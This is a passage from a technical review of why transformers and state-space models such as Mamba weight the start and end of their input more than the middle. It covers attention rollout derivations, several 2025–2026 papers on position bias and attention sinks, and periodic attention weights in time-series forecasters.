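Attention rollout estimates an input's influence across the whole network by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Row $i$ of a layer's matrix $A^{(t)}$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to each position. To include the residual path, rollout replaces the matrix with a mixture:

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad P = R^{(T)} \cdots R^{(2)} R^{(1)}$$

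Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of layer $t$'s output that comes from attention. The last row of $P$ estimates how much each input influences the final position, where a language model predicts the next token.

Three tokens are enough to produce a U-shape. Suppose first that there is no residual path ($\lambda = 1$) and that each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. The first token attends only to itself, the middle token gives a weight of 1/2 to each of two positions, and the last token gives 1/3 to each of three. After one layer, all three inputs have the same influence on the last position.

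In the second layer, the last token again averages three vectors, but two of them are now mixtures. The first token makes up all of its own vector, half of the middle token's and a third of the last token's. Its influence is therefore $\tfrac{1}{3}(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}) = \tfrac{11}{18}$. The middle token gets $\tfrac{1}{3}(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}) = \tfrac{5}{18}$ and the last gets $\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{18}$. The first token has the most influence, even though both layers weight the vectors they average equally, because the other two vectors already contain it.

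Now let half of each layer's output come from the residual path. The middle token then gives 1/4 to the first and 3/4 to itself, and the last token gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Two such layers produce

$$\text{first: } \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{23}{72}, \qquad \text{middle: } \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{17}{72}, \qquad \text{last: } \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{32}{72}$$

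An untrained causal transformer, with no information about order except the mask, weights its input in a U shape that favours the first and last tokens. The first token gains influence indirectly through the other tokens, and the last token keeps its own content through the residual path. Tokens in the middle benefit less from both effects.

Rollout only estimates influence. It assumes that equal attention weights contribute equally, regardless of the value vectors they multiply, although large weights in BERT often fell on short vectors. It also holds the attention weights fixed, ignores the feed-forward networks, and cannot assign an input a negative effect. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether its predictions match measured influence.

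### Collapse onto the first token

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if causal attention layers have no residual connections and their learned matrices stay bounded, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about. The proof can be pictured as tracing influence backwards from the last token. At each layer, the trace moves to an earlier position or stays where it is, with probabilities given by the attention weights. Once it reaches the first token, it stays there, because the mask lets that token attend only to itself. Since the matrices are bounded, softmax gives every permitted position at least some minimum weight $\varepsilon$, so at least that share of the remaining influence moves to the first token at each layer. The influence of any later token $j$ therefore shrinks at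 least as fast as $(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$ with depth $t$.

If the mask lets each token attend only to a few tokens just before it, influence still ends up on the first token of the text, but this takes more layers than with a full causal mask. If the mask lets all tokens attend to the first $K$ tokens, influence ends up shared among those $K$.

Actual transformers do not collapse in this way, and many of them strongly favour recent tokens. One possible reason is the positional encoding. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) builds in a preference for recent tokens by subtracting a penalty proportional to lag from every attention score:

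$$\text{score}_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i-j)$$

Each head has a fixed slope $m$, and after the softmax, each further step back multiplies a token's weight by $e^{-m}$. With $m = 0.1$, Monday's 6 pm reading at lag 24 gets about a tenth of the weight of the 5 pm reading at lag 1 if their keys match the query equally well. Rotary encoding (explained in a later section) can also make weights fall with distance, but Wu and colleagues find its effect much weaker.

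ALiBi alone does not produce a U, however. Wu and colleagues show that after $t+1$ layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at lag $x$ is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes by which information can travel $x$ positions forward, and it grows with lag. The exponential is the combined penalty along any one route. Their product rises to a single peak at a lag of about $t/(e^m - 1)$ and then falls. In a 24-layer network, the peak is about 35 tokens back for a slope of 0.5 and about 2,300 back for a slope of 0.01. Depending on the text's length, this produces recency, primacy or a peak in the middle, but never high weight at both ends.

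With three tokens, if each step back halves the weight, two layers without a residual path give influences of 0.32, 0.35 and 0.33, so the middle token has slightly more influence than the others. Wu and colleagues left the gap between their theorem and real models as an open problem, and two papers in 2026 closed much of it by including the residual path.

### The shape before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, asks what position bias a transformer has before it has learned anything. In a network with random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so all scores are close to zero and the softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the past. This is the three-token example at full size, and it has an exact solution. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without residual connections, the density of influence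 after $H$ layers is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

For one layer this equals 1 everywhere, so all positions have equal influence. With two layers, half of the total influence comes from the first 19% of the text, and with four layers, from the first 2.5%. With 24 layers, half comes from an opening stretch far shorter than one token in any real text. This is another form of the collapse that Wu and colleagues describe.

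To add the residual path, suppose that each layer mixes with weight $\alpha$ and passes the token through unchanged with weight $1-\alpha$. Write $\rho_r(x)$ for the density above with $r$ layers in place of $H$. Chowdhury's result is then a weighted average over the number of layers $r$ in which mixing occurs:

$$\rho_{\text{res}}(x) = w_0\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} w_r\,\rho_r(x), \qquad w_r = \binom{H}{r}\,\alpha^r (1-\alpha)^{H-r}$$

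The first term, which comes from the path that skips attention in every layer, is a spike on the final token alone. The rest falls steadily from the start of the text to the end. The lowest point is therefore just before the final token, and the "U" is closer to an L with a spike at its right edge.

Chowdhury tested this on the 24-layer architecture of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with random weights and 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured influence as the gradient of the summed output scores with respect to each input. The rank correlation between the formula and the measurements was 0.99. Since 2,047 of the 2,048 positions lie on the slope, the correlation mostly confirms primacy. The plots also have the predicted spike at the end. Removing the rotary encoding left the profile almost unchanged, again with a correlation of 0.99. Two GPT-2 models with different positional encodings had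 the same overall shape, so no particular encoding causes it.

The paper also describes the middle as a "factorial dead zone" of order $1/(H-1)!$, or about $4 \times 10^{-23}$ for 24 layers. That factor comes from the formula without residual connections. With residual connections, the term for a single mixing layer has no such factor and greatly increases the middle's weight. Chowdhury acknowledges that paths that skip some layers raise the minimum. The measured ratio between peak and trough in the untrained network was only about 100, so the middle is at a disadvantage, but a far smaller one than the factorial factor implies.

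Chowdhury then compared the random network with the trained Qwen2-0.5B on 200 question-answering texts. The trained network still had the U-shape, with a ratio of about 1,000, but its recency spike had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, and narrow new peaks had appeared. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, those peaks fell on the joins between excerpts, where the untrained network had none.

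Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the built-in shape, and suggests this is because the gradients that could teach a model to use the middle are weak there. But the ratio grew tenfold during training, which an architecture that merely resists change would not explain. Training that rewards use of the two ends might explain it.

### Three forces in trained models

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) apply rollout to trained models with one change. Rollout usually sets the attention share $\lambda$ to one half in every layer, but they measure it from how much the attention update adds to the length of the vectors passing through the layer. If those vectors have length 10 and the update adds 2 in the same direction, $\lambda$ is 2/12, or about 0.17.

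In their theory, causal masking shifts influence towards the start, a little further with each layer. Stronger residual connections (smaller $\lambda$) keep influence near the end, and positional encodings that favour recent tokens also shift it that way. The proofs assume that later tokens attend to later positions overall, in the sense that, for any cutoff, a later token gives no more total weight to positions before the cutoff than an earlier token does. Averaged attention patterns from real models violate this assumption rarely and by tiny amounts.

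The three-token example shows how the forces trade off. In the rows marked ALiBi, each step back halves the attention weight.

| Attention | Layers | Attention share $\lambda$ | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Even | 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Even | 12 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Even | 12 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| ALiBi | 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
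| ALiBi | 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| ALiBi | 4 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

At a share of one half, two layers produce a U-shaped weighting that favours the start and end of the input, but by twelve layers nearly all the weight is on the start. At a share of 0.1, the U shape remains after twelve layers. With ALiBi, two layers favour only the end of the input, and adding two more restores enough weight at the start to produce a shallow U.

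Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that in an infinitely deep network, influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of the attention shares over all layers is infinite, and does not if it is finite. Any constant share, however small, therefore eventually leads to collapse. Their theorem generalises Wu and colleagues' theorem, in which the share is 1 in every layer. It doesn't apply directly to real networks, where the sum is always finite, but it explains why rollout with a fixed share of one half does so badly on deep models.

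The predictions were compared with gradients in ten language models on three collections of text, 30 settings in all. Error was measured as the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a share of the text's length. The error was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections and 0.60 for rollout with the residual share fixed at one half. Using measured residual shares reduced it to 0.09, or about 23 positions in a text of 256 tokens.

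For the five models that use ALiBi, these predictions use only the mask, the slopes and the average attention shares, with no information about content. A close match is therefore good evidence that the average influence profile is mostly structural. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the new method was still the best for every model, but it barely beat the fixed half for two smaller ALiBi models (0.14 against 0.15, and 0.16 against 0.18).

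The team also repeated the comparison with occlusion, blanking out one token at a time. The error was about the same, at 0.10, and the two measures of influence differed by 0.06. As a harder test, they multiplied the attention updates in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted in advance how influence would shift at each end. All 24 predicted directions were right, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero, and the shifts were generally smaller than predicted.

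The three forces do not guarantee a U-shaped profile. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample that satisfies all their assumptions. In it, the last token directs 98% of its attention to the middle token, which ends up with 84% of the influence. They also warn that two profiles can have different shapes even when the Wasserstein distance between them is small.

These effects don't depend on the input being text, so they would also apply to a demand forecaster with a causal mask and residual connections. In a 168-hour window, the reading at lag 168 is also the first token. A plot with peaks at lags 1 and 168 could therefore reflect a weekly cycle or just the two ends of the window. Lengthening the window to 200 hours would help tell them apart, since a weekly peak would stay at lag 168 and a primacy peak would move to lag 200.

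### Where the theories disagree

Chowdhury calls Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument partly circular. They describe the bias as architectural but take their attention shares from trained networks, so their results cannot separate the effect of architecture from what the model has learned. Herasimchyk and colleagues stress that they calculate those shares without using any measurement of influence. That rules out fitting the prediction to its target, but it doesn't answer Chowdhury's objection, because the shares still depend on training. The dependence is greater for models with rotary encoding. Setting the content of queries and keys to zero in these models would also remove the rotation, so the predictions for them use averages of real attention patterns and value vectors.

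Herasimchyk and colleagues object in turn that Chowdhury's formula is a special case of theirs, with even attention and a constant share, and that it has the wrong shape. It produces a falling slope and a spike on one token, whereas trained models have broad rises at both ends. Both criticisms seem right. Chowdhury's experiments are better evidence that a bias exists before training, but the measured shares describe the bias of a trained model much better.

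They also differ over positional encodings. Chowdhury argues that efforts to flatten them, such as ALiBi, misunderstand the problem, because the U-shape appears without them. The mathematical argument covers only rotary encoding, which has no systematic effect at the start of training because rotating random vectors leaves them random. ALiBi's penalty does not depend on learned vectors and acts from the first training step. Once a model has learned its queries and keys, rotary encoding can affect the attention weights as well.

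All three theories leave out the feed-forward networks, and none predicts accuracy. Chowdhury states that the gradient measure does not directly capture retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to accuracy for future work.

### Attention sinks

In many trained language models, a few heads give most of their weight to the first token, even when it is only a marker or a common word. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, and the first token is the one position that every later token can attend to.

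Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the mask. They call a token a centre node if information from it can reach every position, directly or through other tokens. Under an ordinary causal mask, only the first token qualifies. When each token sees only a short stretch of the past, sinks form on the first token of the whole text rather than that of each stretch. When all tokens see a prefix, sinks form on every token of the prefix. Both patterns fit the theory, as do experiments they cite in which replacing softmax with ReLU, a function that can set a weight to exactly zero, reduced the sinks.

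An attention sink is a large attention weight within a single layer, whereas the theorems concern influence accumulated over many layers. In the untrained network that the primacy formula describes, token 1,000 gives the first token a weight of about 1/1,000, the same as any other token. The first token has great influence there even though it isn't a sink in any head. This undercuts Chowdhury's claim that the formula reveals the "true origin" of attention sinks, because the concentrated weights must develop during training, even if the mask determines which tokens receive them.

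A token can also receive a large attention weight but have little influence on the output, as BERT's separator token does. Plain attention rollout would count that weight as influence, which is one reason Herasimchyk and colleagues include the value vectors when they analyse models with rotary position encoding.

### A learned U-shape

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, propose that the U-shape is an adaptation to training data. Some text requires a model to recall things from anywhere in the input, but much of it mostly requires recalling what came last. They suggest that a model that learns to do both would favour both ends.

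They tested this by training GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 models from scratch on memory tasks from psychology. Each input was a list of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order. In the running-span task, it had to output only the last one to seven nouns before a cue. A third group of models trained on both tasks together.

Models trained on free recall showed primacy in the order of their answers. They recalled items almost perfectly throughout the list, but strongly tended to begin with the first ones. Training on running span produced recency. Training on both tasks gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve on free recall. The larger Llama model still recalled almost everything, and showed a preference only in the order of its answers, which now began at either end of the list. The main results also held when models filled in missing stretches of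 a sequence, a task closer to ordinary text prediction.

Recency follows directly from a task that requires recalling recent items. Primacy is harder to explain, because free recall requires every item equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to processing the list in order. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and has no attention sinks, also developed primacy on free recall. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, did not. In the causal transformers, disrupting attention sinks removed the primacy effect and impaired free recall, but did not affect running span. Sinks therefore seem to help recall across a long list, as well as absorb surplus attention weight.

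### What separates the two accounts

Untrained networks provide the clearest evidence for the architectural explanation. Chowdhury found that both ends of the input have high influence even before any data has shaped the network. However, an untrained network cannot retrieve anything, so this evidence applies only to influence.

Architecture alone is not enough to make accuracy U-shaped, with peaks at the start and end of the input. GPT-2 developed different recall patterns depending on its task. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query. When the match was equally likely to be at any position in the training sequences, the networks favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly, but their accuracy was not U-shaped. It became U-shaped only when the training data placed the match sometimes at the first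 position and sometimes at the last, and not when the data favoured the first, middle or last position alone.

Accuracy can be U-shaped across input positions even without a causal mask. Liu and colleagues tested models whose encoders, like T5's, have no causal mask over the input. Accuracy hardly depended on position for inputs of the lengths seen in training, but became U-shaped for longer ones. The lack of a position effect at familiar lengths fits the architectural account, in which the mask produces primacy. The U at longer lengths does not fit that account, and suggests that unfamiliar lengths are a further cause.

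Architecture limits what training can achieve. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with matches at both ends, networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour the first position but not the last. With a positional encoding, they learned to favour both. The two accounts are therefore compatible, because the mask makes some preferences easier to learn than others, and the data determine which ones a model learns.

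The comparison between T5 and the recurrent network is weaker evidence, because the two differ in many ways besides whether they read in order. A cleaner test would train one architecture twice, once on tasks that use all positions equally and once on tasks that favour the ends, and track influence and accuracy by position throughout training. If the architectural account extends to accuracy, both models should become less accurate on information in the middle. If only the second does, but influence remains U-shaped in both, then low influence in the middle would poorly predict whether a model can find a fact there.

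## Why do state-space models recall the start and end best?

State-space models have no attention heads, but at least one large Mamba model also recalls facts best when they are at the start or end of its input. A state-space layer shrinks older content at every step, which explains the strong recall at the end (recency) but makes the strong recall at the start (primacy) harder to explain.

### How fast influence fades

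Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove a limit on how much an old input can matter to a state-space layer. They measure the influence of input $x_s$ on output $y_t$ by the size of the gradient, and show that

$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| \le C\, A_{\max}^{\,t-s}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest fade factor of any state at any step, and $C$ does not depend on $s$ or $t$. If $A_{\max}$ is 0.9, the limit falls by 90% about every 22 steps.

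An input affects later outputs through what it writes to the state and how much older content its step size erases. Each later step multiplies both effects by a decay factor of at most $A_{\max}$.

The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, the layer's coefficients at each step vary smoothly with that step's input alone, and each state has its own fade factor strictly between 0 and 1. Mamba meets these conditions, as do S4 (an earlier state-space model with fixed coefficients) and several kinds of linear attention. Computing the step size from the input doesn't avoid the limit, because a small step size brings the fade factor close to 1 but never to 1.

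But the limit shrinks much more slowly when the factor is closer to 1. A factor of 0.99 halves the limit every 69 steps, and a factor of 0.9999 halves it every 6,900. The theorem is therefore compatible with Gu and Dao's toy model, which recalled a token across a million steps.

The theorem also doesn't prove that nearer inputs always matter more. Wang and colleagues say in an appendix that these models give strictly more "attention" to nearer tokens, but they compare only the fades and ignore how strongly the layer wrote each input. In the earlier four-step example, the first input outweighed the last because it had a much larger step size.

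Measurements provide better evidence for recency. Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the gradient against distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found roughly straight lines, meaning that influence fell by a roughly constant factor per step. The lines appeared even before training, so the statistics of text cannot be the only cause. They also compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In Pythia, the earliest and nearest tokens had the most influence on the last token, while in Mamba the influence came mostly from the nearest tokens, with no comparable rise at the start.

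Two further tests also found recency without primacy. Wang and colleagues hid false statements, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in long documents and asked about them. Mamba-Codestral-7B answered more accurately when the statement was nearer the end, while the transformer Mistral-7B did about equally well at every position. The team also trained small three-layer models to classify images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, then replaced 32 pixels with noise:

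| Pixels replaced | Mamba accuracy | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 58.0% |
| First 32 | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| 32 in the middle | 51.5% | 49.8% |
| Last 32 | 12.6% | 53.5% |

For Mamba, noise did more damage the later it came. For the transformer, it did the most damage at the start.

### Deeper models and over-smoothing

Stacking layers lets information travel further. When Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models on texts of 8,192 tokens, performance improved with depth, levelled off at around 32 to 48 layers, and got worse at 64 and 72. With texts of 2,048 tokens, models with more than 48 layers did worse than one with 16.

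They attribute this to over-smoothing. A state is a kind of running average, so each layer makes the vectors at different positions more alike, until they are hard to distinguish in later layers. They prove that two states in a sequence of length $T$ can differ by at most $1 - A_{\min}^{T-1}$ times the largest difference between the inputs written to them, where $A_{\min}$ is the smallest fade factor. For long sequences this multiplier is almost 1, so the theorem guarantees very little smoothing. Their measurements are more convincing, because the vectors in a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters became alike faster with depth than those in a transformer of the same size.

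Fade factors near 1 preserve old content but blur positions together, while factors near 0 keep positions distinct but forget the past. Wang and colleagues therefore fixed one state's factor at 1 and another's at 0, which they call polarization. On a task that required recalling one of 256 key-value pairs, this raised a four-layer Mamba's accuracy from 33.5% to 81.6%. In a two-layer model, fixing one factor at 1 was enough to raise accuracy from 36.0% to 56.4%, so fading had been limiting recall. (A factor of exactly 1 also breaks the theorem's assumption, so the limit on influence no longer applies.)

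### What slow fading cannot explain

Within a single state, the first input fades at every step where a middle input fades, and also at the steps before the middle input arrives. If the layer writes both with equal strength, the first input's trace can at most equal the middle input's, as it would if the state never faded. Slow fading can therefore explain why a model recalls the start at all, but not why it recalls the start better than the middle. Something else must favour early inputs. The layer might write them more strongly, several states might combine in a way that suppresses recent inputs, or early inputs might suffer less interference from other content.

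### Recall in Falcon Mamba

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found both primacy and recency in Falcon Mamba 7B, a language model without attention. They gave it lists of 8 to 128 subject-relation-object triples, such as "Mike likes Sara". The prompt then repeated the subject and relation of one triple, and the model had to supply the object. Each word was a single token, and no subject or object occurred in more than one triple. The team tested 50 sequences for every position.

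Accuracy was high for triples at both ends of the list and lower in the middle. With 50 sequences, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the curve's overall shape is more reliable than any single point.

To find where the model kept the first triple, Airlangga and colleagues multiplied each state's fade factors from the second token to the end of the list. This product, the memory coefficient, is the fraction of the first token's trace that survives. They classed a channel as long-memory if more than 70% of its states had a coefficient of at least 0.7. A list of 64 triples is about 256 tokens long, counting full stops, so a state needs an average fade factor of about 0.9986 to reach 0.7. The long-memory channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

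The team then intervened in the three layers with the most long-memory channels. They set these channels' transition matrices, which hold the fade factors, to zero at the time step of the first triple. This erases whatever the state held before that step. Recall of the first triple fell sharply, but doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

The result also held in Mamba 1.4B, although the team had to intervene in more layers and the largest drop came with looser thresholds of 0.5. The drop was smaller with 32 triples, which Airlangga and colleagues attribute to the model's already poor recall of the first triple. Primacy in the smaller model therefore seems to weaken as the list grows.

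These interventions are good evidence that the slow channels carry the first triple, but much weaker evidence that they cause primacy. A channel that preserves the first triple preserves the middle ones at least as well, since those decay over fewer steps. The intervention also takes place before the later triples arrive, so it could hardly have damaged them directly. The comparison with random channels is less demanding than it looks, because most of those channels probably fade quickly and would soon have lost the erased content anyway. Erasing the slow channels just after a middle triple would be more informative. If recall of that triple fell just as sharply, these channels would be a general store for old content, and primacy would still need explaining.

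Other sets of channels may also matter as much. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) identified heads in Mamba-2 that respond strongly to the marker at the start of a text. Silencing them greatly worsened the model's predictions for the next few tokens, but silencing a different set of heads, with only 13 of 254 in common, did at least as much damage. Comparing only with random channels would not have revealed this.

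### Distractors, repetition and the starting state

When Airlangga and colleagues inserted random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell at every position, with the largest drop near the end. A mixture of fast- and slow-fading channels fits this result better than channels that all fade at the same constant rate. The fast channels hold mainly the last few triples, which the random tokens push out, while the slow ones hold traces of the whole list. With a single rate, the extra tokens would shrink all traces by the same factor, so recent triples would keep the same relative advantage.

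The U was deeper when every triple used the same relation. Airlangga and colleagues suggest that repetition changes the step size so that the model forgets faster, but their measurements fit this poorly. In sequences where one token recurred every 2 to 64 positions, the average step size was smallest when the token recurred most often, which implies slower forgetting and weaker writing of new inputs to the state. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect in the early layers. The deeper U may have a simpler cause. When the relations vary, both words in "Mike loves" help identify the triple, but when every relation is "likes", only the name does.

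Mamba's state normally starts at zero. Airlangga and colleagues replaced the zeros with random numbers between 0 and 1, one layer at a time. In layer 31, this improved recall of the middle triples and flattened the U-shaped recall curve, so they suggest that starting from zero favours early positions. They report this for only one layer, and it is not obvious why random numbers should help the middle of the list in particular.

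*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) also connects the zero start with primacy, but it measures the influence of early tokens on predictions rather than recall. It compares a model's prediction from the full text with its prediction when the earliest tokens are missing. On inputs four times as long as those in training, the predictions of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model depended strongly on the first tokens. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the states that occur soon after a zero start.

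*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) describes a related failure, in which Mamba-2 does not forget enough. A fixed-size state can hold a limited number of items before they overlap, and beyond a certain length the early tokens interfere with recall of both early and recent ones. Overlap can explain poor recall, but it doesn't by itself explain why the start is recalled better, because items that add up in a state without fading all interfere with one another, whatever their order.

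### Primacy without recency in S4

*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) trained a single S4 layer to remember lists of 64, 128 or 256 different integers. The model then received a second list, about half of it new, and had to classify each integer as present in or absent from the first list. The task rewarded memory for every position equally.

The model recognised the earliest integers most accurately and showed no recency effect. The latest integers were hardest to recognise when the test came straight after the list. The model had never seen human language, so it cannot have learned the primacy effect from the way people write.

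In Morita's experiments, primacy did not require a particular starting range for the step sizes, although Airlangga and colleagues cite the work as showing that primacy depends on how they are initialised. Primacy appeared when the initial step sizes lay between 0.001 and 0.1, and also when the upper limit was 1. In both cases, training moved most of them below about 0.03, and longer lists led to smaller values still. When Morita froze them at their initial values, the model failed to learn the task at all, so the step sizes clearly matter.

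Morita points out that small step sizes are only a necessary condition, because they preserve old inputs without making recent ones harder to recall. Interaction between states might account for the rest. Suppose two states have $A = -1$ and $A = -2$, contribute with opposite signs, and share a step size of 0.01. Up to a constant, the weight at lag $x$ is then

$$e^{-0.01x} - e^{-0.02x}$$

Each state fades steadily, but the terms almost cancel for the latest input, and their combined weight is largest about 69 steps back. This would fit the poor recall of the latest integers, though Morita did not test this explanation and leaves the cause open.

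### Do the hidden attention weights show the same U?

Accuracy and channel interventions do not reveal the shape of the hidden attention weights. The closest evidence comes from *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026), which visualised these weights in Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that weight on the first token grew with depth and dominated in the later layers. This is primacy, but only on a single token. The recall curve describes whole triples, each several tokens long, so a peak on the first token would not explain good recall across the first few triples.

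Other recall tests give different curves. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, filled prompts with random tokens, repeated one token at intervals, and measured how strongly each model predicted the tokens that had followed each earlier occurrence. They averaged over thousands of prompts so that no particular word could favour a position. A Falcon-Mamba model favoured the early occurrences, and Recurrent-Gemma, which combines a recurrence with local attention, gave a U-shaped curve. In a second task, where a short cue identified one of five episodes, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable for episodes near the end, although fading alone would make those episodes the easiest to recall.

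| Source | Model | What it measures | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba, about 150M and 1.4B | Influence on the last token | Recency |
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-Codestral-7B | Accuracy on a hidden statement | Recency |
| *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization* | Mamba-2 1.3B, beyond its training length | Influence of the earliest tokens | Strong influence at the start |
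| Airlangga and colleagues | Falcon Mamba 7B | Accuracy on triples | U-shape |
| Morita | One-layer S4 | Accuracy on integers | Primacy |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Falcon-Mamba | Probability of repeating an earlier continuation | Primacy |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Hidden attention weight | Peak on the first token, growing with depth |

No row gives all three quantities for the same model and inputs, so it is still unknown whether a U in accuracy goes with a U in the weights. (A later section examines a solar forecaster with U-shaped weights.)

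Some of the apparent conflict arises because average influence and recall accuracy measure different things. In ordinary text, the next word usually depends on recent words, so distant tokens can have little influence on average. But when a question is about the first triple, a model that answers correctly must be using that triple, because changing its object would change the correct answer. The same model could therefore be influenced most by recent tokens on average and still recall the first and last triples most accurately.

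### What Mamba shares with transformers

Like a masked transformer, Mamba passes information only forwards, so stacking layers adds routes from early positions to late ones. Suppose that every layer has the same constant fade factor $a$, and ignore the gates, convolutions and residual paths. After $t+1$ layers, the combined weight at lag $x$ is proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, a^x$$

This is Wu and colleagues' formula for a transformer with ALiBi, with $a$ in place of $e^{-m}$. With 48 layers and $a = 0.8$, the weight peaks about 188 steps back, so on a shorter input the weight would be highest at the start. Adding the residual path would restore weight at the end. The same two effects could in principle give Mamba a U-shaped weighting, although Wang and colleagues' measurements of trained models show no sign of the peak at the start.

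Wu and colleagues' proof that influence collapses onto the first token does not apply to Mamba, because Mamba's hidden attention weights can be zero or negative. Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar result with a different method. They treat depth as continuous and track the direction of each token's vector through the network. In nearly all cases, the vectors of all later tokens line up with the first token's vector or its exact opposite. The main version of the theorem assumes that every layer has the same parameters and every channel has the same step size and fade rate, so it leaves out the differences between fast and slow channels that Airlangga and colleagues' account depends on.

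A peak on the first token also has a different cause in each architecture. Attention sinks are commonly attributed to softmax weights having to sum to one, an explanation that does not apply to Mamba. Jiang and Zhang found that Mamba's step sizes tend to be unusually large at boundary tokens such as the start marker and line breaks, so the layer writes these tokens into the state more strongly. This is one way an early input could gain an advantage. But the start marker contains no facts, so a strong trace of it would not obviously help the model recall the first triple.

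Wu and colleagues' attention networks and Morita's S4 layer, all small models, favoured early positions even though their training tasks rewarded every position equally. This is the clearest parallel between the architectures. Passing information only forwards cannot fully explain the bias, because an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, recalled all positions about equally well when Morita trained it on the same lists.

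## Where do periodic weights come from?

Weights on a time series can depend on the calendar as well as the edges of the window, with peaks every 24 hours or every seven days. An early and clear case is the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting model that Lim, Arık and colleagues designed partly so that people could read its attention weights (*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, 2019).

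Because ordinary heads have separate value matrices, a weight of 0.3 in one head multiplies different content from a weight of 0.3 in another, and their average has no exact meaning. Lim and colleagues made all heads share one set of values $V$. With $H$ heads and attention matrices $A_1, \dots, A_H$, the layer then computes

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h V = \Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h\Big) V$$

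The layer therefore applies exactly this averaged matrix to the values. The model has only one attention layer, so no later layer mixes the positions again. But an LSTM runs over the window before the attention layer, so the vector at Monday 6 pm also carries information from the preceding hours.

For every forecast in the test data, Lim and colleagues recorded the averaged weight on each position in the window. They then plotted the mean and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles against position.

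| Data | Look-back window | Pattern in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of 370 customers | 168 hours | Clear daily spikes |
| Traffic on 440 freeways | 168 hours | Clear daily spikes |
| Grocery sales | 90 days | Weaker weekly peaks, most weight on the last few days |
| Volatility of stock indices | 252 trading days | About equal everywhere |

A flat average can hide changes over time. For the S&P 500, the weights were about equal in calm periods but concentrated on sharp trend changes during the 2008 financial crisis.

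Newer plots of weight against lag often have no such rhythm. In *SVTIME*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined an image model that forecasts a series folded into a picture with one column per period, such as a day. The model attended mainly to the last several columns when forecasting the first future period, and more evenly to the whole history when forecasting the most distant one. In Snellman's economic model, shocks and regime changes shifted weight to the most recent lag. Attention over a time series is therefore not periodic by default, so a daily spike needs an explanation.

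### Content that repeats every day

The electricity model receives the hour of day as an input. Any key computed only from the hour of day repeats every 24 steps, so its match with a given query does too. For example, if queries and keys both contain the cosine and sine of the hour, their dot product is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi (h_i - h_j)}{24}\Big)$$

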